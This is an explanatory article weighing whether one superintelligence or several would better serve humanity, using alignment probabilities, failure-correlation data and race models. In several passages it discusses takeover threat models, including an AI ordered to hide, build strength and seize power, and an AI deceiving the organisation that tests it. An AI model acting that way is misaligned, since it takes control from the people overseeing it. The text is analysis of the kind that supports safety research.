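# Whether One Superintelligence or Several Would Be Better for Aligned AI

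## What is being compared, and how outcomes are measured

A superintelligent AI is a machine that does nearly all intellectual work far better than the best humans. No one knows how to guarantee that such a machine will share human goals, so if humanity builds several, some may serve human interests while others pursue something else. The future would then depend partly on how many of them last. One might overpower its rivals or stop them from arising, in which case the outcome would depend almost entirely on that AI's goals. Or several might persist, trading, bargaining or fighting, with none strong enough to command the others. AIs with good goals and AIs with bad ones may then each end up with some part of the world, provided they do not wreck it in the process.

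Researchers disagree about which of these futures humanity should prefer. Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether rival AIs would keep their agreements. The rest is about what counts as a good result, so people who agree on the facts can still rank the futures differently.

### One AI or several

The idea of a single ruling power goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

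Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses multipolar scenarios. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 17* (2015), part of an online reading group on the book, describes these as scenarios where no single agent takes over the world. Forecasting such a world also requires knowing how the agents would interact.

The terms "unipolar", "bipolar" and "multipolar" come from international relations, where they describe a world with one centre of power, two, or more than two. The wiki of the EA Forum (2021), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, notes that some writers use "multipolar" for anything that is not unipolar. This looser sense suits AI better, because two rival AIs already raise the problems of bargaining and war that a hundred would. A unipolar outcome is a future in which one superintelligent AI, or one body controlling it, has no rival able to stop it. A multipolar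 outcome is a future in which two or more superintelligent AIs last and none can dictate to the rest.

The boundary between one superintelligence and several is less sharp than these definitions suggest. Bostrom's singleton could be a single mind, but it could also be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a set of cultures that have all come to hold the same values, or a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers reward one another and punish everyone else. By that standard, rivals under an enforceable agreement can amount to a singleton. Beren Millidge's *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) uses "monotheism" for the future with one superintelligence, and includes in it a scenario in which the leading American AI merges with its Chinese competitor and the two split the world between them.

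When two AIs have made a deal, a workable test is to call the world multipolar if either could break the deal and survive. If they have built an enforcer that would destroy any defector, the enforcer is the top decision-maker and the world is unipolar. A unipolar world can still divide its resources between different goals. Suppose an AI with good goals and an AI with bad ones jointly build a successor to carry out a 30–70 split. The successor rules alone, but 30% of the world's resources still go to good ends. The outcome is all or nothing only when a singleton with one set of goals wins outright.

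Multipolar worlds also vary widely. Millidge separates an oligopoly of a few AIs, which game theory can describe, from a "fully diluted" world of almost countless AIs, which economics and evolutionary theory fit better. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that argues for taking multipolar futures more seriously, describes a spectrum from a global authority that runs a single AI and polices everyone else to many AIs, humans and hybrids cooperating through shared institutions. A handful of national AI projects would fall in between.

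### What "aligned" means

An aligned AI is one whose goals match human interests, but this definition doesn't specify which humans. The philosopher Leonard Dung defines the alignment problem as building AI whose goals conform to its designers' wishes (quoted in Thompson, *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, whose 2023 draft is one of the few works to compare the two futures directly, mean an AI whose values agree with those of humanity.

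The two definitions differ most when there is only one AI. If that AI faithfully serves a small group that wants to rule everyone else, it is perfectly aligned in the designers' sense but badly misaligned in the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats this as a catastrophic risk in its own right, because an AI that could dominate humanity and obeyed a few people would give them far more power than any present technology can. If there are several AIs, each faithfully serving its own makers, all of them might be aligned in the designers' sense even though their makers' interests clash.

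The base rate of alignment, p, is the chance that any given superintelligent AI turns out aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that p is the same whether there is one superintelligence or several, and they set it at ten percent in the thought experiment behind their case for several. This assumption simplifies the comparison, but Millidge argues that developers in a world of many AIs could learn from a failed first attempt and do better on later ones, whereas a single superintelligence must be aligned on the first attempt. If so, p would be higher in a world of many AIs. Treating each AI as either aligned or not is also a simplification, since real systems could partly share human goals.

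### Three yardsticks

The aligned share is the fraction of all resources, from 0 to 1, that aligned AIs end up controlling. Nobody knows this share in advance, so a comparison has to consider a range of possible shares and their probabilities. The expected share is the average of the possible shares, weighted by their probabilities. The spread of outcomes is how far the share is likely to be from that average, usually measured by the standard deviation. Survival probability is the chance that humanity neither dies out nor permanently loses control over its future.

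These measures can disagree. A 10% chance that aligned AIs get everything, and otherwise nothing, gives them the same expected share as a guaranteed 10%, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. But the spread is very different, and survival depends on how much aligned AIs need in order to protect humanity, which the expected share does not capture. The table assumes that humanity survives if the aligned share reaches the required level and perishes otherwise. Its last row adds a smaller guarantee.

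| Prospect for aligned AIs | Expected share | Standard deviation | Survival probability if any share is enough | Survival probability if it takes a fifth of all resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of everything | 0.10 | 0.30 | 10% | 10% |
| A sure 10% | 0.10 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| A sure 5% | 0.05 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

If a small share of resources is enough for protection, the sure 5% makes survival ten times as likely as the gamble does, but its expected share is half as large. If protection takes a fifth of all resources, neither guaranteed share is enough, and only the gamble offers a chance of survival. The case for preferring a safe minority stake therefore needs a premise about what a minority can defend. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein supply one when they suppose that humanity could survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs were aligned.

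Humanity can also survive a misaligned superintelligence. Thompson, an economist, assumes a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and asks when it would still leave humans something. If it has no rivals and is patient enough, it taxes people as a self-interested autocrat would, because taking everything now would leave less to take later. Humanity survives, and Thompson counts this as avoiding catastrophe, but a measure that also counts permanent disempowerment would class it as a failure. Much of the apparent disagreement between authors who discuss "survival" may depend on which of these two measures they use.

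The expected share is a good guide to how valuable a future is only if value rises in proportion to resources. *The value of moral diversity*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes that assumption explicit in a toy model of human powerholders. A few powerholders would use distant galaxies for the best ends, a few rivals want the same galaxies for something else, and the rest care little about anything so far away. The value of the future is the share of those galaxies that goes to the first group. While powerholders are so few that neither group is likely to have even one member, adding more raises the expected value. Once both groups are likely to have members, adding more only narrows the spread of outcomes. If one person in 10,000 belongs to each group, the average settles at half of the attainable value. The model is about people, but with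 AIs too, changing the number of parties can make the result more predictable without making it better on average.

### Risk and the value of a gamble

The value of a narrower spread of outcomes depends on attitudes to risk. For example, a coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails has an average payoff of $50. A risk-neutral person would be equally happy with the toss or a guaranteed $50, while a risk-averse person would prefer the guaranteed $50 and might even accept a smaller guaranteed amount instead of the toss.

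Expected utility is the standard way to describe such preferences. Each outcome is assigned a utility, a number for how much the person values it, and a gamble is valued at the probability-weighted average of these numbers. Suppose the utility of a sum of money is its square root, so the second $50 adds less than the first. The toss then has an expected utility of ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5, which is also the utility of $25, so this person would prefer any sure amount above $25 to the toss. Someone who felt the same way about the aligned share would prefer any sure share above 1% to a 10% chance of everything, since 0.1 × √1 and √0.01 are both 0.1.

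A second person might also value the toss at $25 because they value every dollar equally but give the bad result a weight of three quarters instead of one half, making the toss worth ¼ × $100. If both people were first given $10,000, the first would value the toss at about $49.94, because an extra $100 would then be worth nearly twice as much to them as an extra $50, while the second would still value it at $25. Expected utility theory can represent only the first person's attitude, in which extra resources matter less and less. Representing extra weight on bad outcomes requires a theory in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the alternatives as well as its probability.

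The difference could matter a good deal for humanity. A person of the first kind may become almost indifferent to risk once humanity has a large and secure holding, while a person of the second kind stays cautious however much is already safe. AIs can differ in the same ways. One commenter on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an earlier instalment of the reading group, guessed that the United States would have refused an even gamble between world dominance and destruction, but that an AI that wasn't risk-averse and was aiming for the whole reachable universe might take it.

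### A young question with borrowed tools

Few works compare the two futures directly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that several AIs would be safer, provided that lasting conflict between them is rare. Thompson also finds that humans would be worse off under a single superintelligence than under competing ones, but all the AIs in that analysis are misaligned, so it doesn't show what would happen with a mix of aligned and misaligned AIs. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a single AI facing a united human authority and leaves several AIs to future work. The posts listed under *Multipolar Scenarios* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, deal mostly with conflict, commitment and failure. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Millidge calls the world of many AIs "still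 fairly underexplored".

Anyone who wants to rank these futures has to rely on theories and evidence developed for other cases. Bargaining theory predicts how parties with different goals would divide resources. Models of war help to explain when they would fight instead, and Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies one to conflict between AIs and people. Experiments with existing AI systems offer some evidence on how AIs treat one another, but these systems are far less capable than a superintelligence.

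Whether one superintelligence or several would be better is a separate question from which outcome is more likely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein coined the name "the polarity problem" for the second question, which they frame as the probability of a unipolar outcome given at least one power-seeking AI with general abilities and a grasp of strategy. They spend most of their draft modelling whether the first AI could attack before the second had a defence ready. They say readers who think one AI would be safer should keep the model and reverse the advice. Bostrom also kept the two questions separate, judging a singleton more likely than not while listing serious drawbacks to having one.

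Anyone deciding how to act has to consider the two questions together, because a step that makes the better future more likely can also do harm along the way. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of adding more AI projects. This would shorten the leader's head start and so favour a world of several AIs, but it would also make it harder for humanity to refrain from building power-seeking AIs at all.

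## The case for several: a smaller chance of getting nothing

The main reason to prefer several superintelligences is that building more than one spreads the risk. If humanity builds only one and it turns out misaligned, humanity has no ally left, whereas a few out of several may still be on its side. The strength of this argument depends on how much protection a few allies could give and on whether each AI's chance of turning out aligned is independent of the others'.

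### The ten-percent thought experiment

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare two futures, assuming that the base rate of alignment, p, is ten percent. In the first, a single superintelligence defeats all the others, and there is a ten percent chance that it is aligned. In the second, a large population of superintelligences competes and cooperates. If each one is an independent draw, the law of large numbers implies that about ten percent of them would be aligned, and these could act as humanity's advocates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be more likely to survive with a minority of advocates than with a ten percent chance of a friendly ruler.

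They also think that even if most of the AIs were misaligned, humans might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics. The comparison is loose, because small states usually have something larger states want, such as votes or territory, and humans would also need something to offer.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several AIs only tentatively, because humanity could die as a bystander in a lasting war between the AIs. They accept that a one-time risk on a single AI might be safer if such wars were likely enough.

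A simple calculation illustrates what the thought experiment establishes. Suppose that n AIs last, that each is aligned with probability p independently of the others, and that each holds an equal part of all resources. The share of resources held by aligned AIs then has an average of p, however many AIs there are, and a variance of p(1 − p)/n.

With p at 0.1, the standard deviation falls from 0.30 with one AI to about 0.09 with ten and 0.03 with a hundred. The chance that aligned AIs get nothing falls from 90% with one AI to 35% with ten (0.9 to the tenth power) and about 0.003% with a hundred.

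Humanity's expected share of resources stays at 10% however many AIs there are. The case for several therefore depends on the value of a dependable share, and above all on whether a modest share is enough to keep humanity alive.

The assumption of equal shares may also be too generous. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a possible "alignment tax", in which the extra constraints on an aligned AI make it slightly less capable than a misaligned one. If ten out of a hundred AIs were aligned and each held half as much as a misaligned AI, their combined share would be about 5%. But the same handicap would make it harder for an aligned AI to become the sole ruler, so it doesn't clearly favour either future.

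### From a share to survival

With ten independent AIs and p at 0.1, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 65%, against 10% for a single AI. This would be a very large gain in safety if one aligned AI could protect humanity from nine others, but perhaps it couldn't. The table gives the probability of survival if humanity needs some minimum number of the ten to be aligned, and compares it with the probability for a single AI that must be aligned.

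| What survival requires | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only AI is aligned | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| At least 1 of 10 | 65% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| At least 2 of 10 | 26% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| At least 3 of 10 | 7% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| At least 5 of 10 | 0.2% | 62% | over 99.9% |
| At least 9 of 10 | almost 0 | 1% | 74% |

When each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned (p = 0.1), ten AIs are safer than one if two aligned AIs are enough for a good outcome, but less safe if three are needed. If five are needed, a single AI is about sixty times as likely to produce a good outcome. At p = 0.9, ten AIs are safer than one even if five must be aligned, because at least five almost certainly will be, while a single AI still has a 10% chance of being misaligned. The ten-percent thought experiment is meant to show the advantage of numbers, but at that value of p the advantage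 disappears if more than two aligned AIs are needed.

In a very large population, the share of AIs that are aligned will be close to p, so survival depends almost entirely on whether p is above or below the share that humanity needs. Take a hundred independent AIs with p at 0.1. If humanity needs 5% of them to be aligned, it survives with a probability of about 98%. If it needs 20%, the probability falls to about 0.2%, compared with 26% for ten AIs under the same requirement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein raise the possibility that each additional AI always makes humanity safer. Under a threshold rule, this holds only if the required share is low enough. When p is below the required share, a few AIs are better than many, because the aligned share of a small group is more likely to be well above p.

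The chance of survival might also rise gradually with the aligned share. If it were the square root of the share, the first few percent would give the most protection, and a sure 10% would give a 32% chance of survival, compared with 10% for the all-or-nothing gamble. If it were the square of the share, small shares would give almost no protection, and a sure 10% would give only a 1% chance.

How many of the AIs must be aligned to protect people depends mostly on whether defence is easier than attack. A single aligned AI might be able to shelter people if shelters were cheap and hard to break. At the other extreme, any one AI might be able to kill everyone, for instance with an engineered disease. If every misaligned AI wanted to, all ten would have to be aligned, and at p = 0.1 the chance of that is one in ten billion.

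### When AIs succeed or fail together

The calculations so far treat the AIs as independent draws, which is probably the weakest part of the argument. Training an advanced AI costs far more than running it, so whoever builds the first superintelligence could run many copies, and most other organisations would find it cheaper to license one than to train a rival. A government that wanted its own system for security reasons would probably imitate the method that had already worked, because a failed attempt would be very expensive. The first AI might also help build and align its successors, and could pass on its faults to them as well as its virtues.

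Alignment researchers call this a homogeneous takeoff, where "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Even if there were dozens of superintelligences, either nearly all would be aligned or nearly all would be misaligned. Such similar AIs might find it easier to cooperate, which would reduce the danger of war between them, but humanity could no longer count on a few being aligned if most were not.

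AIs built with the same algorithms might still develop different goals, because developers would train them further on different data for particular jobs. But this later training might only direct an already general AI towards a task and leave its underlying goals unchanged. In that case, thousands of specialised versions of one AI would be no more independent than thousands of identical copies.

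Even if developers shared nothing, their chances of success would not be fully independent from the point of view of someone deciding today, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. If it is easy, most developers will probably succeed, and if it is very hard, most will fail. Learning that one had succeeded would therefore be a reason to think the others were more likely to succeed.

The correlation ρ measures this dependence. It is 0 if the alignment of one AI gives no information about another's, and 1 if they always share the same fate. To find the variance of the aligned share, add the variances of the n individual outcomes, each p(1 − p), and the covariances of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, each ρp(1 − p), then divide by n². The result is

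variance = p(1 − p) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

When ρ is 0, this is the earlier formula. When ρ is 1, it is p(1 − p), the variance for a single AI, so adding more AIs makes no difference. For values in between, adding AIs shrinks only the second term. At p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.30 for one AI and 0.22 for ten, compared with 0.09 for ten independent AIs. Correlation therefore removes more than three-fifths of the reduction that ten independent AIs would give. Building more would hardly help, because at this ρ no number of AIs can bring the standard deviation below that of two independent ones.

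The effect on survival depends on how the correlation comes about. If all ten AIs are aligned or misaligned together half of the time, and are independent the other half, then ρ = 0.5. The chance of at least one aligned AI falls from 65% to 38%, and the chance of at least two from 26% to 18%, but the chance of at least five rises from 0.2% to 5%. Correlation moves each figure towards 10%, the chance that a single AI is aligned. This lowers the chance of survival if a small minority of aligned AIs can protect humanity, and raises it if a large minority is needed.

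Now suppose instead that the correlation comes from uncertainty about how hard alignment is. A beta distribution, a standard family of curves for an unknown probability, can describe this uncertainty. A curve with an average of 0.1 can give the same ρ of 0.5 if it puts most of its weight near "alignment almost always fails" and a little near "alignment almost always works". The chance that at least one of ten AIs is aligned is then only 26%. So two worlds can have the same average and the same correlation between any two AIs, yet differ a good deal in the chance that humanity gets nothing.

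### How alike current models are

Researchers can't yet measure whether several superintelligences would tend to be aligned or misaligned together, but they have measured how often today's language models make mistakes on the same questions. Those results give some idea of how much variety comes from having many developers.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) provides the measurement closest to ρ. It graded 15 models from nine providers as right or wrong on the same questions. The average correlation between two models was 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Models from different providers were only slightly less correlated than models from the same provider, at 0.46 against 0.53 on the easier mix and 0.38 against 0.40 on the harder test. If the alignment of 15 AIs were this correlated, the variance formula implies that they would spread the risk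 about as well as two independent AIs, or slightly better.

Chen also measured how often every model fails at once, which corresponds more directly to humanity getting nothing. In a larger pool of 67 models from 21 providers, every model missed the same 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.1%. Chen proved that with three or more models the pairwise correlation can't determine this rate, as the two worlds with ρ = 0.5 illustrate. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 questions, so a few faulty answer keys could change it noticeably. But all the models also failed together on 7.9% of programming tasks and 12.7% of science questions without multiple-choice options.

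Language models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three companies, on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while errors among human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. By the variance formula, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones, but three with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to only about 1.2. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data left the result almost unchanged.

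*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a job market in which firms used language models to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of that gap is reasonable, because a weak application should do badly everywhere. Still, for an applicant who needs only one success, having 20 firms gave much less protection than 20 independent decisions would have.

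Kim and colleagues also found that models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. On one public leaderboard with 349 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random. On another, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to over 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong.

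Whether the misaligned AIs share a goal matters in a different way from ρ. It doesn't affect the aligned share, which depends only on how many AIs are aligned, but it could affect survival. Misaligned AIs with a common goal would probably find it easier to unite against humanity's advocates, while those with conflicting goals might each need allies.

Whether models become more alike as they improve is less clear. Kim and colleagues found more agreement on wrong answers between more accurate models, even after allowing for shared developers and similar size. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure designed to correct for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so simple agreement makes good models look similar. Their measure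 takes the agreement observed beyond chance and divides it by the most that is possible beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets. The trend was stronger among models that had been instruction-tuned, a later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Developers do much of their alignment work in the later stages, so separate companies' alignment efforts may be less likely to produce independent results. However, all the questions were multiple choice, and the comparison can't show what causes the similarity.

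Two papers point the other way. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by different models failed together much more often than chance would predict, but that stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. Failures of different programs by the same model remained highly correlated, which fits the view that copies of one AI count as a single draw. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found one cluster with an average correlation of 0.90, but the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12. This is the best evidence here that leading developers can produce AIs with separate weaknesses, but it comes from one pair of models, and the same pair had a correlation of 0.74 in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*.

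It may be possible to choose AIs that are less alike. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the texts of 38 models by compressing them. If two texts take up much less space compressed together than separately, they share patterns, and the models behind them probably produce text in similar ways. Pairs that were more different by this measure shared fewer failures on ten unrelated sets of test questions. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. Variety in the meaning of the models' answers barely predicted shared failure. So variety in how models produce text seems to help, although even the most different pairs failed together more often than expected by chance.

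Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that developers may find it harder to align more varied AIs with the same method, so lowering ρ could also lower p. Suppose that more varied designs made ten AIs fully independent but halved p to 0.05. The chance of at least one aligned AI would be 40%, slightly better than the 38% for ten AIs that shared a draw half of the time. But the expected share would fall by half, and the chance of at least two aligned AIs would drop from 18% to 9%.

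All of this evidence concerns mistakes, and a mistake in chemistry is weak evidence about an AI's goals. Models may share errors because they learned from the same websites, for example, while their goals may depend more on choices that each company makes separately. The correlation for alignment could therefore be lower than these figures. It could also be higher, if all developers rely on one alignment method and that method stops working beyond a certain level of ability. Still, the evidence makes full independence a poor default assumption. A more cautious estimate would treat ten AIs from competing companies as something like two or three independent draws, which at p = 0.1 gives a 19% to 27% chance of at least one success.

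### One aligned AI, but whose?

A central argument for several AIs in *Multipolar AI is Underrated* is that a lone AI might faithfully serve a few would-be rulers. If one organisation controlled the only superintelligence, it could permanently lock in its own values, including ones that much of the world rejects. Control of that organisation would also bring more power than anyone has ever held, so the people who won it might well be the most ruthless. Everyone else would keep their savings, land and legal rights only as long as those in charge allowed. With several AIs under different owners, people mistreated by one owner might at least find protection with another.

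Having several AIs may protect more against bad owners than against failures of training, because competing developers can use the same faulty method while having different intentions. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that all developers use one training method, which has an even chance of making every AI obey its owner and otherwise fails for all of them. Suppose also that each owner independently has an even chance of using an obedient AI for everyone's benefit. A single AI then has a 25% chance of serving humanity. With ten AIs, each with a different owner, the chance that at least one does so is just under 50%. The extra AIs don't change the risk that training fails, but they almost eliminate the risk that every owner is selfish. This assumes that one well-meaning owner is enough, and that the people who win a race to build superintelligence don't all have similar characters.

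A lone AI is also a single point of failure, so if it breaks down, everything that depends on it does too. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that putting all of a capability in one place makes accidents more serious and attracts attackers and extortionists. One organisation would probably test its AI less thoroughly than a whole industry would, so the AI could deceive it more easily. These risks continue after a successful start. A sole ruler with a one in a thousand chance each year of going permanently wrong would have about a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years. With several AIs, the others might be able to contain the faulty one.

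A single system can have some of this protection too. The same essay describes seL4, a small operating-system core that gives each component access only to what it needs, so that an intruder who breaks into one part can't easily reach the rest. A superintelligence could have a similar structure, with separate parts that check one another. This would help against accidents and break-ins, but much less against a wrong goal that all the parts shared.

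The more general reply is that the number of AIs doesn't determine how many people they serve. Ten AIs could belong to ten dictators, and one AI could be controlled by an elected body or governed by an international treaty that gave every country a say. If the worry is that too few people would be in control, it may be better to widen control over one AI than to build more of them. Defenders of several AIs can answer that shared control might not last, because nobody outside a body with no rivals can force it to keep its promises. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that unrivalled power has historically gone together with totalitarian rule. The essay gives no data for this, and every past dictatorship had rivals abroad, so history offers no exact precedent either way.

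A related policy question is whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it very unclear whether this would be good or bad. Its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it considers getting a good version of either arrangement more important than the number of projects. The number of projects may matter more here than the number of AIs. A single project could run thousands of superintelligences, but if they all obeyed the same few people, they would protect everyone else from those people no better than one would.

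## The case for one: conflict, racing and selection

Having several superintelligences spreads the risk that any one of them is misaligned, but it also creates risks that a single one wouldn't. Rivals can go to war, and the danger lasts as long as the rivalry does. Developers racing one another may take less care, which would lower p, the base rate of alignment. Even AIs that start out aligned could lose ground to competitors that spend no resources on people.

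### A danger that returns every year

Building a single superintelligence is close to a one-time risk. If it is aligned and stays that way, humanity is safe from then on, because nobody else is strong enough to start a war. Rival AIs would usually do better to make a deal than to fight, but if deals can break down, the danger of war remains. A war that poisoned the air or blocked out the sun would kill humans even if neither side targeted them and the AIs on both sides survived.

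Suppose that rival AIs have a 1% chance each year of starting a war that kills everyone. Humanity's chance of surviving t years is 0.99 to the power t, which falls to 50% after 69 years and to 10% after about 229. A single AI with p at 0.1 also gives humanity a 10% chance, so after about 229 years several AIs are no safer than one, even if war is the only risk they pose. If ten independent AIs begin with a 65% chance that at least one is aligned, and one is enough to protect people, their advantage over a single AI with p at 0.1 disappears after about 186 years. With p at 0.9, the single AI becomes safer after 11 years.

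A lower yearly chance of war only delays this. At 0.1% a year, the chance of survival falls to 10% after about 2,300 years, which is a short time for a civilisation that might otherwise last for millions of years.

The danger probably also grows with the number of rivals. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* imagines a world where alignment works, in the sense that every AI obeys its owner. More and more owners get an AI that can improve itself, until one of them orders theirs to hide, build up its strength and take over. Surprise attacks are easier to launch than to stop, so whoever moves first probably wins. The essay concludes that a handful of AIs under a few governments could coexist for a while, "but not indefinitely". If each AI independently had a 0.1% chance of attacking in any year, the yearly chance of at least one attack would be about 1% with ten AIs and about 9.5% with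 a hundred. On these assumptions, adding AIs would make war more likely, although it would also make the share of AIs that are aligned more predictable.

The yearly danger may fall over time, however. Rivals could learn to verify each other's promises or build better defences, and people could spread so far into space that no single war would reach them all. If the danger started at 1% and halved every ten years, humanity would have about an 86% chance of surviving indefinitely. If it halved every fifty years, the chance would be about 48%. But the danger has to fall fast enough. If it were 1 in 100 in the first year, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third, and so on, the chance of survival would still drop to 10% after about 890 years and keep falling towards zero.

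We can't tell from history how fast the danger would fall. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons by 1949, and no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war since. That is encouraging, but even if the chance of such a war were 1% every year, there would be a 46% chance of going 77 years without one.

A sole ruler can also go wrong later, so it is not strictly a one-time risk. If it had a 0.1% chance of going wrong each year, rivals with a 0.05% yearly chance of war would be safer in the long run. The case for one AI therefore depends on the claim that it is easier to keep a single mind stable than to keep the peace between several.

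Some ways of removing the danger would also make the world unipolar. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* ends with the hope that the first groups to control such AIs will declare a moratorium on building more, use the AIs they have to enforce it, and share the benefits widely. If no group could defy the enforcer, the outcome would be unipolar even with the benefits shared. The risk of recurring war therefore supports having a single enforcer more than it supports having a single set of goals.

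### Racing for first place

Competition can also do harm before any superintelligence exists. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The smaller μ is, the more winning depends on cutting safety rather than on capability.

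Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

The simplest version assumes that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. At equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

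s = μ/(en),

or full safety if μ is at least en. Once there are enough teams for s to fall below 1, doubling their number halves the winner's safety.

A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so less capable teams take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and it chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it.

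The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from these formulas when enmity is 0.5.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 5 | 5 teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

When cutting corners gives a large advantage (μ = 1), five teams are more dangerous than two, regardless of what they know. When skill decides the race (μ = 5) and teams know only their own capability, five are safer than two, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. The risk is never higher when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, than when they know more. When teams already know their own capability, also learning their rivals' lowers the risk slightly at μ = 1, but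 at μ = 5 it raises the risk for five teams from 1.3% to 22%.

The winner's safety in this model corresponds to p, the probability that an AI is aligned, so we can compare the harm from racing with the protection from having many AIs. Suppose a single careful project would have p = 0.5, and a race between many projects lowers it to 0.2. Ten independent AIs would still have an 89% chance of including at least one that is aligned and a 62% chance of including at least two, both better than the careful project's 50%. Their chance of including at least three would be only 32%. Aligned AIs' expected share of resources would fall from 50% to 20%, however many AIs there were.

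However, Armstrong and colleagues modelled a race to build the first AI, and their model stops once somebody has built it. It therefore describes a dangerous route to a unipolar outcome. It supports having fewer rival projects, but a single project could still build several AIs. The prospect of ruling alone may also be why teams race so recklessly. In the model, when two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if enmity is 1 and zero if enmity is 0.5. A team that expects to keep a secure share of the future even if it loses has less to fear from a rival's success, so a credible promise that several parties will share power could raise p.

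A more recent model supports the same conclusion. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) asked when each of two states would find it in its own interest to stop developing superintelligence. Each state either pauses, which carries no risk, or races. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure the researchers based on expert surveys. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and equals 1 if the winner takes everything. A loss of control does harm C to each state. The leader's chance of winning depends on its lead and on how uncertain the technology is.

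With equally capable states, W = 1 and the lower of the two levels of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plotted, their formulas produce these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race, whatever they expect the other to do.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and races if it doesn't.
- If C is above about 8.9, both states pause regardless.

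Unequal states can get stuck in a different way, with the leader pausing while the laggard races to catch up. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both behave alike, this happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Reducing the winner's advantage makes restraint easier. Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the two thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9.

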